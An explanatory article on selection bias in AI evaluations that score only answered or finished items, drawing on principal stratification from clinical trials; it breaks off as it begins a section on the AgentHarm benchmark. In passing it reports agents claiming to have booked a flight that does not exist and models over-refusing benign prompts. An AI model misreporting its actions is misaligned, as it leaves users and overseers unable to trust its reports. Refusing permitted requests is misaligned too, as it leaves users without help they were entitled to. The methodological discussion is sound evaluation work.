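# Selection bias from scoring only completed or answered tasks in AI evaluations

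## Why scores on answered items can mislead

An AI evaluation gives a system a fixed set of items, such as questions, requests or programming tasks, and scores the results. Some items produce nothing to score because the system declines them or runs out of time or money. Evaluators often drop those items and average the rest. Training and ability both affect which items a system declines or finishes, so when evaluators compare two systems, or one system before and after further training, the two averages can cover different items. The resulting selection bias can make training that reduced harm appear to have increased it, and can rank an agent that gives up easily above one that persists.

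### Refusals, abandoned runs and two kinds of average

A refusal evaluation records which requests a model declines, whether at the start of its response or partway through. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 language models on four sets of prompts, some benign and some toxic. Two of the models also acted as judges, labelling each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These labels give an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts a model refuses, and a harmful compliance rate, the share of toxic prompts for which it produces unsafe content. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models. On one prompt set, the model Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts but still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones.

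An agent evaluation tests a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. The grader may check the final state of the environment as well as what the agent wrote, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

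Some attempts are never graded because the agent gives up, runs out of time or budget, or crashes before producing a finished result. These abandoned runs are common. In the experiments on four tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 80.7% of runs finished and 19.3% ran out of budget.

A whole-set score averages over every assigned item, with a stated value for refused or unfinished items. A conditional score averages over only the items that the system answered, completed, passed or otherwise selected by its own behaviour. Coverage is the share of assigned items that enter a conditional score. The harmful compliance rate is a whole-set score because every toxic prompt stays in the denominator and a refusal counts as a safe output. An average over the finished agent runs would be a conditional score with 80.7% coverage.

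One identity connects the three quantities:

whole-set score = coverage × conditional score + (1 − coverage) × stated value for the gaps

Readers can therefore work out the whole-set score from the conditional score only if they also know the coverage, which evaluators do not always report. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that audits of social bias in chatbots often discard refusals before scoring, and that without the refusal rate a reader cannot tell the denominator of the reported bias rate.

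Let *a* be the version of the system, 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one. For each item, R(a) is 1 if version *a* answers it and 0 if not, and Y(a) is the score of that answer. Y(a) is undefined when R(a) is 0. Statisticians call R(0), R(1), Y(0) and Y(1) potential outcomes, meaning what would happen on a given item under a given version, whether or not anyone ran it. For agents, R(a) is best read as describing a single run, because whether an agent finishes a task depends partly on chance. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the same setup often finished a task on some runs but not on others.

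### A safer model with more harmful answers

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests more often, then tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 700 are openly harmful. The other 300 disguise their purpose, for example as fiction or a technical query, and tend to draw fuller and more dangerous answers. A grader scores the harm of each answer from 0 to 1, and a refusal counts as 0.

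| Type of request | Number | Average harm if answered | Answered by old model | Answered by new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 700 | 0.3 | 700 | 100 |
| Disguised | 300 | 0.8 | 300 | 300 |

The old model answers all 1,000 requests. Its total harm is 700 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.8 = 450, or 0.45 per request and per answer. The new model refuses 600 of the 700 overt requests and answers the other 400 of the 1,000 requests as before. Its total harm is 100 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.8 = 270. Harm per request falls 40% to 0.27, while harm per answer rises 50% to 0.675.

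Both figures are correct. The safety training only removed 600 mildly harmful answers. On the 400 requests that both versions answered, average harm was 0.675 both before and after the training. A reader who saw only harm per answer would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model more harmful.

Harm per answer can rise even when the answers themselves improve. Suppose the training also lowers the harm of every remaining answer by 0.1. Total harm drops to 100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.7 = 230, or 0.23 per request, but harm per answer is 0.575, still well above the old 0.45.

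The error can also favor the new model. If the model still refused 600 requests, but these included all 300 disguised requests and 300 of the overt ones, it would answer 400 overt requests. Harm per answer would then fall to 0.3 with no change in any answer. If the refusals fell evenly across both types, harm per answer would stay at 0.45. Coverage is 40% in all these cases, so low coverage is a sign that the conditional score may mislead, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the error.

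*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives a hypothetical medical example with the same structure. An aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but doesn't change anyone's risk of a heart attack. Yet among patients who develop kidney failure, the probability of a heart attack differs by 0.06 between the treated and the untreated, because the treatment changed which patients develop kidney failure.

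### A weaker agent with a better success rate

Scoring only finished tasks can make an agent look better when it solves fewer tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. It solves 54 + 12 = 66 of the 100 tasks. If it instead abandons every hard task and does equally well on the easy ones, it solves 54 of the 60 tasks it finishes. Its conditional score, which counts only finished tasks, rises from 66% to 90%, while its whole-set score, which counts abandoned tasks as unsolved, falls from 66% to 54%.

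In both examples, the system drops low-scoring items, which raises the average over the rest. This makes the safer model look worse when the score measures harm, and the weaker agent look better when it measures success. The stated value of zero for a dropped item is the best possible score for harm and the worst for ability. Few people would object to it for refused harmful requests and unsolved tasks. Zero is harder to justify for refusing a harmless request, which causes none of the harm a harm grader measures but leaves the user with nothing.

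### How selecting on answers links training to the items

A small causal graph shows where the error comes from. Its four variables are the system's version, the type of item, whether the system answers, and the answer's score. An arrow runs from version to answering because the training adds refusals. Item type has an arrow to answering, because overt requests are easier to recognise and refuse, and another to the score, because disguised requests lead to worse answers. There may also be an arrow from version to score, which is the effect an evaluator wants to measure, but there is none in the 1,000-request example.

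Both versions of the model receive the same 1,000 requests, 30% of which are disguised, so version and disguise are unrelated across the full set. Among answered requests, the disguised share is still 30% for the old model but 75% (300 of 400) for the new one. Scoring only the answered requests therefore links the training to disguise, and because disguise affects harm, the training appears to affect harm too.

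Whether a model answers an item is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Conditioning on a collider can produce an association between its causes where the full population has none, as the primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traced many differently named biases in epidemiology to this structure and distinguished them from confounding, in which a common cause affects both the exposure and the outcome. The distinction matters for AI evaluations because a shared test set removes confounding by the choice of items but does not prevent the selection bias that dropping refusals can introduce.

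The algebra is short. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives it for a randomised experiment, and it carries over directly to two versions tested on the same items. Write E for an average over items and a vertical bar for "among those where". The two conditional scores are then

E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] for the new version, and E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1] for the old one.

The conditions after the bars differ. The new version's average runs over the items that the new version answers, the old version's average runs over the items that the old version answers, and these are different sets whenever the training changes who answers what. If the old version answers everything that the new one does, as in the example, the gap between the two scores splits into two parts:

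- the change in the answers to the items that the new version still answers, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R(1) = 1];
- the change in the mix of items, E[Y(0) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1].

In the original example, the answers contribute 0 and the mix contributes 0.675 − 0.45 = 0.225, so the mix accounts for all of the apparent deterioration. In the variant with milder answers, the answers contribute −0.1 and the mix contributes 0.225, which add up to the misleading rise of 0.125.

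More data does not help, because a test with 100,000 requests in the same proportions would give 0.675 again, with a narrower margin of error.

Restricting a comparison by something that the change under study can affect is called selection after treatment. Statisticians have warned against it since at least the 1950s, but researchers still do it. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) checked 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 (46.7%) had selected on or adjusted for something the treatment could have affected. In nine, the article's own analyses showed that the treatment had changed the variable. They also show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

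One of the political science cases closely resembles a refusal evaluation. White, Nathan and Faller emailed American election officials a question about voter identification, signing some emails with Latino names and others with non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the rest. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but a missing reply has no friendliness to measure, just as a refusal has no answer to grade for harm. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, objected that looking only at replies "de-randomizes" the experiment, since the officials who answer a Latino name may differ from those who answer a white one. Among replies alone, Latino names received friendly treatment 3.5 percentage points less often, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. When Coppock counted every missing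 reply as not friendly, the gap grew to 6.1 points and the interval excluded zero. This larger gap includes the difference in reply rates, so it is not a better estimate of the difference in friendliness among replies.

### Trusting an answer and judging a change

A conditional score is not wrong in itself. Someone who has just received an answer may want to know how far to trust it, which is a prediction question, while someone deciding whether to release the new version wants to know what the training changed, which is a causal question. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, describe prediction as mapping some features of the world to others, and causal inference as predicting what the world would have been like if something had been different. Doing well at one is no evidence of doing well at the other, as *Statistics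 in the Age of AI* (2026) also says.

A known puzzle about newborns shows how the same number can be useful for prediction but misleading about causes. Smoking during pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low-birthweight babies die more often. Yet among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. The usual explanation is that some other causes of low birthweight, such as birth defects, are more dangerous than smoking and more common among the small babies of non-smokers. A doctor can use the association to estimate the outlook for a particular small baby, but Hernán and colleagues warn that an analyst who interpreted it causally would conclude that smoking benefits small babies.

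In the invented examples, too, the useful score depends on who is using it. A moderator who reads the new model's answers to harmful requests should expect an average harm of 0.675, and a figure of 0.27 would lead them to expect too little. A customer who receives finished work from the agent that skips hard tasks can expect 90% of it to be right, provided the customer's tasks resemble the test set. A manager choosing the agent that will get more of a backlog done needs to compare the agents' scores over all tasks, 54% and 66%.

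Selective classification, a branch of machine learning, relies on conditional scores for this reason. Its classifiers may decline to label an input, and researchers measure the selective risk, which is the average error over accepted inputs only. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set the risk in advance and had the classifier reject as many inputs as it needed to stay within that limit. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, their classifier had a coverage of almost 60%. They could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from its five best guesses for at most 2% of the accepted photographs. That guarantee is useful to anyone who has another way of handling the rejected photographs.

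*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to formulate selective classification, which are to maximise coverage while keeping risk below a set limit, or to minimise risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum. Comparing two classifiers at equal coverage is a reasonable way to choose which one to deploy. But equal coverage does not mean that the difference in their risks measures the effect of whatever distinguishes them, because two classifiers that each accept 60% of the photographs may accept different ones.

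Comparing two versions' scores on answered items does not estimate a definite causal effect until the evaluator specifies which items the effect is for. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Identification multiplicity across study designs* about medical comparisons among surviving patients, where the treatment affects who survives. The evaluator can score the whole set, or compare the versions only on items that both would answer, which form what medical statisticians call a principal stratum. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so often can only put bounds on the effect among patients who would survive either way. An AI developer can run both versions on every item to see which ones both answer, although whether a version answers may vary between runs.

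## Clinical trials in which patients die before the outcome is measured

Trials of treatments for serious illness often aim to measure quality of life as well as survival, for example by testing breathing, memory or independence a year or two after treatment begins. Patients who die before then have no score. If the treatment affects who dies, the survivors in the treated and untreated groups may be different kinds of patient, and comparing their average scores can mislead. The same problem arises when AI models are compared on the harm they do only in the requests they answer. Statisticians call it truncation by death, and their main method for handling it is principal stratification.

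*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) describes a case from the early 1990s, when the company Amgen was developing a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and patients usually die when their lungs fail. The main outcome was forced vital capacity, roughly how much air a patient can blow out, after two years. Many patients died before then. Rubin, a Harvard statistician, joined as a consultant because the analysts were trying to treat the absent measurements as missing data.

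Methods for missing data assume that a value exists but was not recorded. This is true of a patient who skips a clinic visit, but a patient who has died has no value to recover, as Zhang and Rubin (2003) point out in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*. Many trials have both kinds of missing outcome. In *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials*, Li, Allore and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an English trial in which about half of the 1,189 participants, most of them elderly, received safety sensors in their homes and the rest received their usual care. After 12 months, 127 participants had died or become too ill to report their quality of life. Another 62 were presumably alive but had not answered for reasons unrelated to health, and for 237 the investigators knew neither survival nor quality of life. Li and colleagues estimated the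 missing scores of people who were alive or whom their model classified as alive, and left the other missing scores undefined. They counted people with severe dementia as dead, so "death" in this literature can mean any event that leaves an outcome without a meaningful value.

Filling in scores for patients who died would estimate the effect in a hypothetical setting where nobody died, as Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes*. Investigators can instead assign death a score, such as zero, and average over all patients, which produces a whole-set score. Tong and colleagues object that this combines survivors and the dead by a subjective rule. Rubin makes the same point with two imaginary patients. A weak 90-year-old may prefer a poor quality of life to death, while an Olympic athlete may not.

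### Four kinds of patient

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. In potential-outcomes notation, R(1) here is 1 if a patient given the drug would be alive when the outcome is measured, and R(0) is 1 if the same patient given placebo would be. Y(1) and Y(0) are the quality of life the patient would have at that time on the drug and on placebo. The four combinations of R(1) and R(0) define four principal strata.

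| Principal stratum | Alive on drug, R(1) | Alive on placebo, R(0) | Effect on quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 1 | 1 | Y(1) − Y(0) |
| Protected | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Never-survivors | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Only always-survivors have a quality of life under both treatments. The average effect among them is the survivor average causal effect:

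SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R(1) = R(0) = 1]

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives the two properties the method relies on. A patient's stratum does not depend on the treatment received, so any comparison of treatments within a stratum is a causal effect. Observed survival, however, can depend on treatment. A protected patient survives if given the drug and dies if given placebo, but belongs to the protected stratum in both cases.

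The slides apply the definitions to a trial of 336 intensive-care patients on ventilators. Doctors regularly interrupted sedation for half of them to let them wake, and gave the other half standard care. The survival rate was 58% in the first group and 39% in the second. Comparing later mental function only among survivors would be biased, because the intervention affected who survived. Counting death and poor mental function together as one bad outcome would avoid that bias, but the difference in deaths would dominate the result. The survivor average causal effect is the intervention's effect on mental function alone, among patients who would have survived with or without it.

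### Survivors as mixtures of strata

Let A, P, H and N be the shares of always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors among all patients. Patients who are alive on the drug are either always-survivors or protected, and patients who are alive on placebo are either always-survivors or harmed. The averages among survivors are therefore

drug: [A × E(Y(1) | always-survivors) + P × E(Y(1) | protected)] / (A + P)

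placebo: [A × E(Y(0) | always-survivors) + H × E(Y(0) | harmed)] / (A + H)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the naive difference, which equals the survivor average causal effect plus two error terms:

- plus P/(A + P) times the gap on the drug between protected patients and always-survivors, E(Y(1) | protected) − E(Y(1) | always-survivors);
- minus H/(A + H) times the gap on placebo between harmed patients and always-survivors, E(Y(0) | harmed) − E(Y(0) | always-survivors).

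In Rubin's main example, always-survivors make up 20% of patients, and their average quality of life is 900 on the drug and 700 on placebo, an effect of +200. Protected patients, who survive only on the drug, make up 40% and average 600. Harmed patients, who survive only on placebo, make up 20% and average 800. The remaining 20% die either way. Drug survivors are one-third always-survivors and two-thirds protected, so they average 700. Placebo survivors are half always-survivors and half harmed, so they average 750. Comparing survivors therefore gives a difference of −50, which suggests that the drug lowers quality of life, even though it improves overall survival and raises quality of life for everyone who would survive on either treatment.

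Both error terms are zero if, in each arm, the patients who survive only because of their treatment have the same average score as the always-survivors. More generally, Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state that conditioning on the observed value of an intermediate variable such as survival has no valid causal interpretation unless that variable is essentially random given the treatment and the patients' recorded characteristics.

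### Why randomisation does not identify the strata

Randomisation splits each stratum evenly between the arms, apart from chance, so investigators can estimate the effect on survival by comparing the arms' survival rates, which are 60% and 40% in Rubin's example. But they can't tell which stratum a patient belongs to, because they see whether the patient survives under only one of the two treatments. Every group they can observe may therefore contain two strata.

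| Observed group | Strata it may contain | Strata left if the drug kills nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, alive | always-survivors, protected | always-survivors, protected |
| Drug, dead | harmed, never-survivors | never-survivors |
| Placebo, alive | always-survivors, harmed | always-survivors |
| Placebo, dead | protected, never-survivors | protected, never-survivors |

Even the sizes of the strata remain uncertain. Investigators learn two survival rates, A + P and A + H, but the four shares have three degrees of freedom. *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"* (Imai, 2008) gives the range that the data allow. The share of always-survivors is at most the lower of the two survival rates and at least the larger of zero and the sum of the two rates minus 1.

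If 90% of patients in a hypothetical trial survive on the drug and 60% on placebo, always-survivors make up between 50% and 60% of patients. In the intensive-care trial, survival was 58% and 39%, so the range is zero to 39%. The survival rates alone do not show that any patient would have lived under both kinds of care.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the invented trial measures quality of life from 0 to 1. Among survivors in the drug group, one-third score 0.2, one-third 0.5 and one-third 0.8, for an average of 0.5. Survivors in the placebo group average 0.6, so the naive difference, drug minus placebo, is −0.1.

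The most cautious calculation gives every dead patient the lowest possible score and then the highest. With 10% of drug patients dead, the whole-set average on the drug lies between 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. With 40% dead on placebo, the average there lies between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76. Combining the lowest drug average with the highest placebo average, and then the reverse, gives worst-case bounds on the difference:

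0.45 − 0.76 = −0.31 and 0.55 − 0.36 = +0.19

These bounds need no assumption about who dies. Their width is the sum of the two death rates times the length of the scale, here 0.5, so they are wide whenever many scores are missing, even if the treatment has no effect on survival. They also apply to an average over all patients, which requires a value for those who died. They suit a trial in which patients fail to return a questionnaire better than one in which patients die.

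In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) applied worst-case bounds to a randomised study of the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Four years after assignment, more than 40% of participants were out of work. The bounds on the wage effect ran from −75% to +80%, which Lee described as almost as consistent with extremely large losses as with extremely large gains.

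### Trimming bounds and monotonicity

The bounds can be much narrower if we assume that the drug kills nobody who would have lived on placebo. This assumption, that R(1) ≥ R(0) for every patient, is called monotonicity. With no harmed patients, everyone who survives on placebo is an always-survivor. In the invented trial, always-survivors then make up exactly 60% of patients and average 0.6 on placebo, which leaves only their average on the drug unknown.

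For every 100 patients given the drug, 90 survive. Sixty of them are always-survivors and 30 are protected. The share of protected patients among drug survivors is

(0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 = 1/3

Nobody knows which third it is, but the possibilities have limits. No 60 of the 90 survivors can average less than the 60 with the lowest scores or more than the 60 with the highest. If the 30 protected patients are the ones who score 0.8, the always-survivors score 0.2 and 0.5 in equal numbers and average 0.35. If the protected patients are the ones who score 0.2, the always-survivors average 0.65. Subtracting the placebo average of 0.6 gives the trimming bounds:

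0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25 and 0.65 − 0.6 = +0.05

The interval includes the naive difference of −0.1, but also zero and small positive effects. The lower average among survivors who took the drug could therefore come entirely from very ill patients whom the drug kept alive, so it is not evidence that the drug reduces anyone's quality of life.

Zhang and Rubin derived bounds of this kind in 2003, and Lee developed the trimming procedure outside any medical setting. Lee proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. This is because, as in the example, each end of the interval corresponds to a possible set of patients that would produce exactly the observed results. If the drug could cause deaths but never prevent them, the same method would apply with the placebo survivors trimmed instead.

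The width of the trimming bounds depends on the gap between the two groups' survival rates, not on how many patients die. In the Job Corps study, about 54% of people had no wage in week 90, yet Lee's bounds on the effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%. When the two groups are equally likely to have a wage and monotonicity holds, nobody has a job only because of the programme, so comparing workers introduces no selection bias. After four years the estimates were less precise, but Lee could still reject effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

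This approach depends mainly on monotonicity. Lee acknowledges that job counselling might have led some people into employment and others to leave it for further education, which would violate this assumption. If the two flows were equal, employment rates would match even though the workers in the two groups were different people. As a partial check in this case, Lee suggests comparing the workers' characteristics from before the study. A difference would count against monotonicity, but the check misses a violation when the people entering work resemble those leaving it.

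### When a treatment can also kill

Tong and colleagues consider monotonicity usually plausible when researchers have tested an intervention in pilot studies and expect it to help patients survive, but doubtful when a trial compares two active treatments, since each may save patients whom the other would not. Survival rates test the assumption only weakly. Imai notes that monotonicity implies that deaths on the drug cannot exceed deaths on placebo. Rubin's example passes that test, with 60% survival on the drug and 40% on placebo, although the drug harms a fifth of the patients. Rubin suggests that a real drug could do this by causing fatal side effects in some people, or by making patients feel so much better that they overexert themselves.

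Zhang and Rubin also derived bounds without monotonicity. They use the smallest number of always-survivors that the data allow, because the average of a smaller group can differ more from the average of all survivors. In the invented trial, that number is 50 per 100 patients. The lowest 50 scores among the 90 drug survivors average 0.32 and the highest 50 average 0.68. The 60 placebo survivors may now include 10 harmed patients, so their scores need trimming too. Suppose half of them score 0.4 and half 0.8. Their lowest 50 scores then average 0.56 and their highest 50 average 0.64, so the bounds are 0.32 − 0.64 = −0.32 and 0.68 − 0.56 = +0.12. Lee notes that this method fails when the two survival rates add up to 1 or less, since there might then be no always-survivors. It therefore fails for the intensive-care trial, where the rates add up to 0.97.

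Another assumption, stochastic dominance, is that for any threshold, the share of always-survivors who score above it is at least as large as the share of other survivors in the same arm who do. This is plausible if patients who would survive either way are healthier to begin with. Imai shows that under both assumptions, the naive difference is the lower bound, so comparing survivors can only understate the drug's benefit.

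| Assumptions | Bounds in Rubin's example (true effect +200) | Bounds in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −200 to +200 | −0.32 to +0.12 |
| Monotonicity | −150 to 0 | −0.25 to +0.05 |
| Stochastic dominance | −100 to +150 | −0.14 to +0.08 |
| Both | −50 to 0 | −0.10 to +0.05 |

Both assumptions are false in Rubin's example, and every interval that relies on either of them misses the true effect. An analyst who wrongly assumed monotonicity would conclude that the drug cannot improve quality of life.

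### Principal ignorability and a single estimate

Investigators who want one number instead of an interval usually add an assumption called principal ignorability. It concerns patients who had the same recorded characteristics, X, before treatment. Among those of them who survive on the drug, always-survivors and protected patients must have the same average quality of life. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, state it as

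E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1, R(0) = 1, X] = E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1, X]

Suppose the investigators in the invented trial recorded whether each patient's illness was mild or severe at enrolment. The table shows the results per 100 patients in each arm.

| Illness at enrolment | Patients in each arm | Alive on drug | Their average quality of life | Alive on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 50 |
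| Severe | 40 | 30 | 0.3 | 10 |

Under monotonicity, the 60 always-survivors are 50 mild cases and 10 severe ones. Under principal ignorability, the investigators can use the average of all mild drug survivors for the mild cases and the average of all severe drug survivors for the severe ones. The always-survivors' average on the drug is then (50 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3) / 60 = 0.55, and the effect is 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05. Half of the naive difference came from the extra severe cases among the drug survivors.

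The same calculation can be done by weighting each patient who survived on the drug by the probability that a similar patient would survive on placebo, divided by the probability that a similar patient would survive on the drug. Mild cases get a weight of 5/6 and severe cases a weight of 1/3. When patients differ in many characteristics instead of one, statisticians estimate these probabilities with a model. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions and software for this approach.

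Barnatchez and colleagues call principal ignorability a strong condition. It links quality of life on the drug to survival on placebo, and no trial can check it because no patient receives both treatments. It would fail, for example, if investigators had not recorded frailty and frail patients were both less likely to survive on placebo and had worse quality of life on the drug. The assumption is easier to believe when investigators record more of the characteristics that predict survival and quality of life. If they recorded none, it would mean assuming that patients who survive on the drug have the same average quality of life whether or not they would have survived on placebo, and the estimate would be the naive −0.1.

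Good measurements taken before treatment can sometimes help identify a patient's stratum. In the Amgen trial, several readings of each patient's lung capacity before treatment predicted both survival and later lung capacity well. In an idealised version of his example, Rubin supposes that quality of life at enrolment is close to 800 for always-survivors, 500 for protected patients, 900 for harmed patients and 300 for never-survivors. Investigators could then tell the strata apart and recover the true effect of +200 without assuming monotonicity or principal ignorability. Measurements taken after treatment begins don't help in the same way, because the treatment may have changed them.

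Investigators can also use the shape of the score distribution. If they assume that scores in each stratum follow a bell curve, survivors drawn from two strata may show two humps, and a statistical model can estimate the size and average of each. Rubin applied this to his example and narrowed the effect to either +100 or +200. Both values remained possible because always-survivors and harmed patients were equally numerous, so nothing in the data showed which hump in the placebo group belonged to which stratum.

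### Sensitivity analysis

When an assumption is doubtful, investigators can ask how badly it would have to fail before their conclusion changed. For principal ignorability in the invented trial, let d be the amount by which always-survivors on the drug outscore protected patients with the same severity of illness. Among mild cases on the drug, 10 of the 60 survivors are protected, so the always-survivors' average is 0.6 + d/6. Among severe cases, 20 of the 30 survivors are protected, and the always-survivors' average is 0.3 + 2d/3. Weighting these by 50 and 10 gives

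effect among always-survivors = −0.05 + d/4

The estimate reaches zero at d = 0.2. A doctor who thinks patients saved by the drug probably score at least 0.2 lower than otherwise similar patients should not conclude that the drug reduces quality of life.

Investigators can also drop principal ignorability and use illness severity to tighten the trimming bounds. Suppose the mild drug survivors are 10 patients scoring 0.2, 20 scoring 0.5 and 30 scoring 0.8, and the severe ones are 20 scoring 0.2 and 10 scoring 0.5. Trimming 10 patients from the mild group and 20 from the severe group gives an average for always-survivors between 0.50 and 0.65. The effect then lies between −0.10 and +0.05, compared with −0.25 and +0.05 when severity is not used. The lower bound rises because the 30 patients who score 0.8 are all mild cases, and at most 10 mild cases can be protected.

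Analysts can also relax monotonicity by degrees. If 5 patients in every 100 are harmed, the original bounds of −0.25 and +0.05 widen to about −0.28 and +0.08. Because 10% of patients on the drug die, at most 10 in every 100 can be harmed, and that maximum gives the bounds of −0.32 and +0.12 calculated without monotonicity. Barnatchez and colleagues use a similar method in which analysts vary the average rate of violations and how much that rate differs between kinds of patient.

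### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that nobody can identify the patients whom the result describes. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be small or may not exist, in which case its role in decision-making is unclear, and that the estimates rely on assumptions no real experiment could refute. Barnatchez and colleagues partly answer the first complaint by showing that, under monotonicity, investigators can estimate the number of always-survivors and their average characteristics without assuming principal ignorability. Investigators still can't identify individual always-survivors, because two patients with the same recorded characteristics may belong to different strata. In the invented trial, 60 of every 100 patients are always-survivors, and 50 of those 60 have mild illness. That is 83%, compared with 60% of everyone enrolled,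 so the result mostly concerns the less severely ill.

Their method also addresses a complication in trials that measure patients repeatedly. The longer the follow-up, the fewer patients are always-survivors, meaning those who would survive to the end of it under either treatment. Effects at six months and at two years therefore apply to different groups, and an apparent change over time may partly reflect the change in who is included. Barnatchez and colleagues recommend reporting, at each time point, how much the always-survivors differ from the patients who enrolled.

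Even a well-described stratum may not be the group that a decision concerns. A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know whether the patient is an always-survivor. In the invented trial, the drug keeps 30 more patients in every 100 alive, so an effect of −0.05 on always-survivors' quality of life would be a poor reason to withhold it. Rubin replies that companies often test new drugs on very sick patients, while doctors later prescribe them to healthier people, most of whom would survive either way. Someone who believes they are healthier than the typical trial patient may also care more about the always-survivors' results than about the average. These are good reasons to report the effect among always-survivors together with the effect on survival, but not to report it alone.

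The alternative is to give death a value and compare whole-set scores. If death counts as 0 in the invented trial, the drug averages 0.45 and placebo 0.36, a gain of 0.09. If death has the value v, the gain is 0.09 − 0.3v, so the drug does better if v is below 0.3. Rubin objects that such a calculation "conflates facts with value judgments". In a variant of his example with four strata of equal size, survival is the same in both arms and the always-survivors gain 200, but counting death as zero gives an average benefit of zero. His objection is a good reason not to present the result as a finding about quality of life. But a doctor or patient must still weigh the chance of death against the quality of survival, and stating the value given to death at least lets others see it and change it.

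In *Principal Stratification* (2011), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal graphs, made a broader criticism. He separated four uses of the idea, as a way to classify patients by their responses, a way to approximate an average over everyone, the real subject of a research question, and an "intellectual restriction" that limits researchers to studying effects within strata. He accepted the first three and gave censoring by death as an example of the third. He objected to the fourth because it replaces the question researchers set out to answer. For example, a researcher who wanted to know how much a grandfather's income affects a child's education, other than through the father's education, would have to study only families in which the income had no effect on the father's education. In a discussion printed with the article, Pearl wrote that all but one of the papers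 he had read on principal stratification seemed to him to have this fault.

In *Imagine a Can Opener*, Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez (2012) argued that analysing principal strata can be meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, and may be inappropriate even then. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011) defended this kind of analysis in *Commentary on "Principal stratification – a goal or a tool?"* with the example of HIV vaccine trials. Some outcomes, such as the course of the infection, exist only for participants who become infected, and they argued that the vaccine's effect on some of these outcomes is of scientific interest.

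Pearl's distinction is useful for judging current applications, which extend well beyond cases where death prevents measurement. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their tutorial with a trial of 732 patients with advanced kidney cancer, which compared interferon alone with interferon plus the drug bevacizumab. Median survival was 17.4 months with interferon alone and 18.3 months with both, but many patients stopped their treatment early. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the effect among patients who would have continued under either treatment, an approach that drug regulators' guidance now recognises. Every patient in this trial has a survival time, so an average effect over all patients exists and restricting the analysis to a subgroup is a choice. When patients die before a quality-of-life assessment, there is no such average unless someone assigns a value to death. Zhou and colleagues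 take no side in the wider dispute, but note that some critics prefer mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate event.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* favours separable effects, another way of avoiding unobservable strata. Investigators suppose that a treatment has two components, one that acts on survival and one that acts on the outcome of interest, and ask what would happen if patients received only one of them. A future trial could test the answer if someone could make the components separately. A drug may have no such components if it affects survival and quality of life through the same biological action.

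## AgentHarm: harm scored among requests the agent did not refuse

An agent that refuses a harmful request has usually done no harm, so evaluators can score the refusal as zero and average over every request. AgentHarm, a benchmark that the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, includes this average and another over only the requests that the agent did not refuse. Models rank very differently on the two averages.

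### Three numbers for each model

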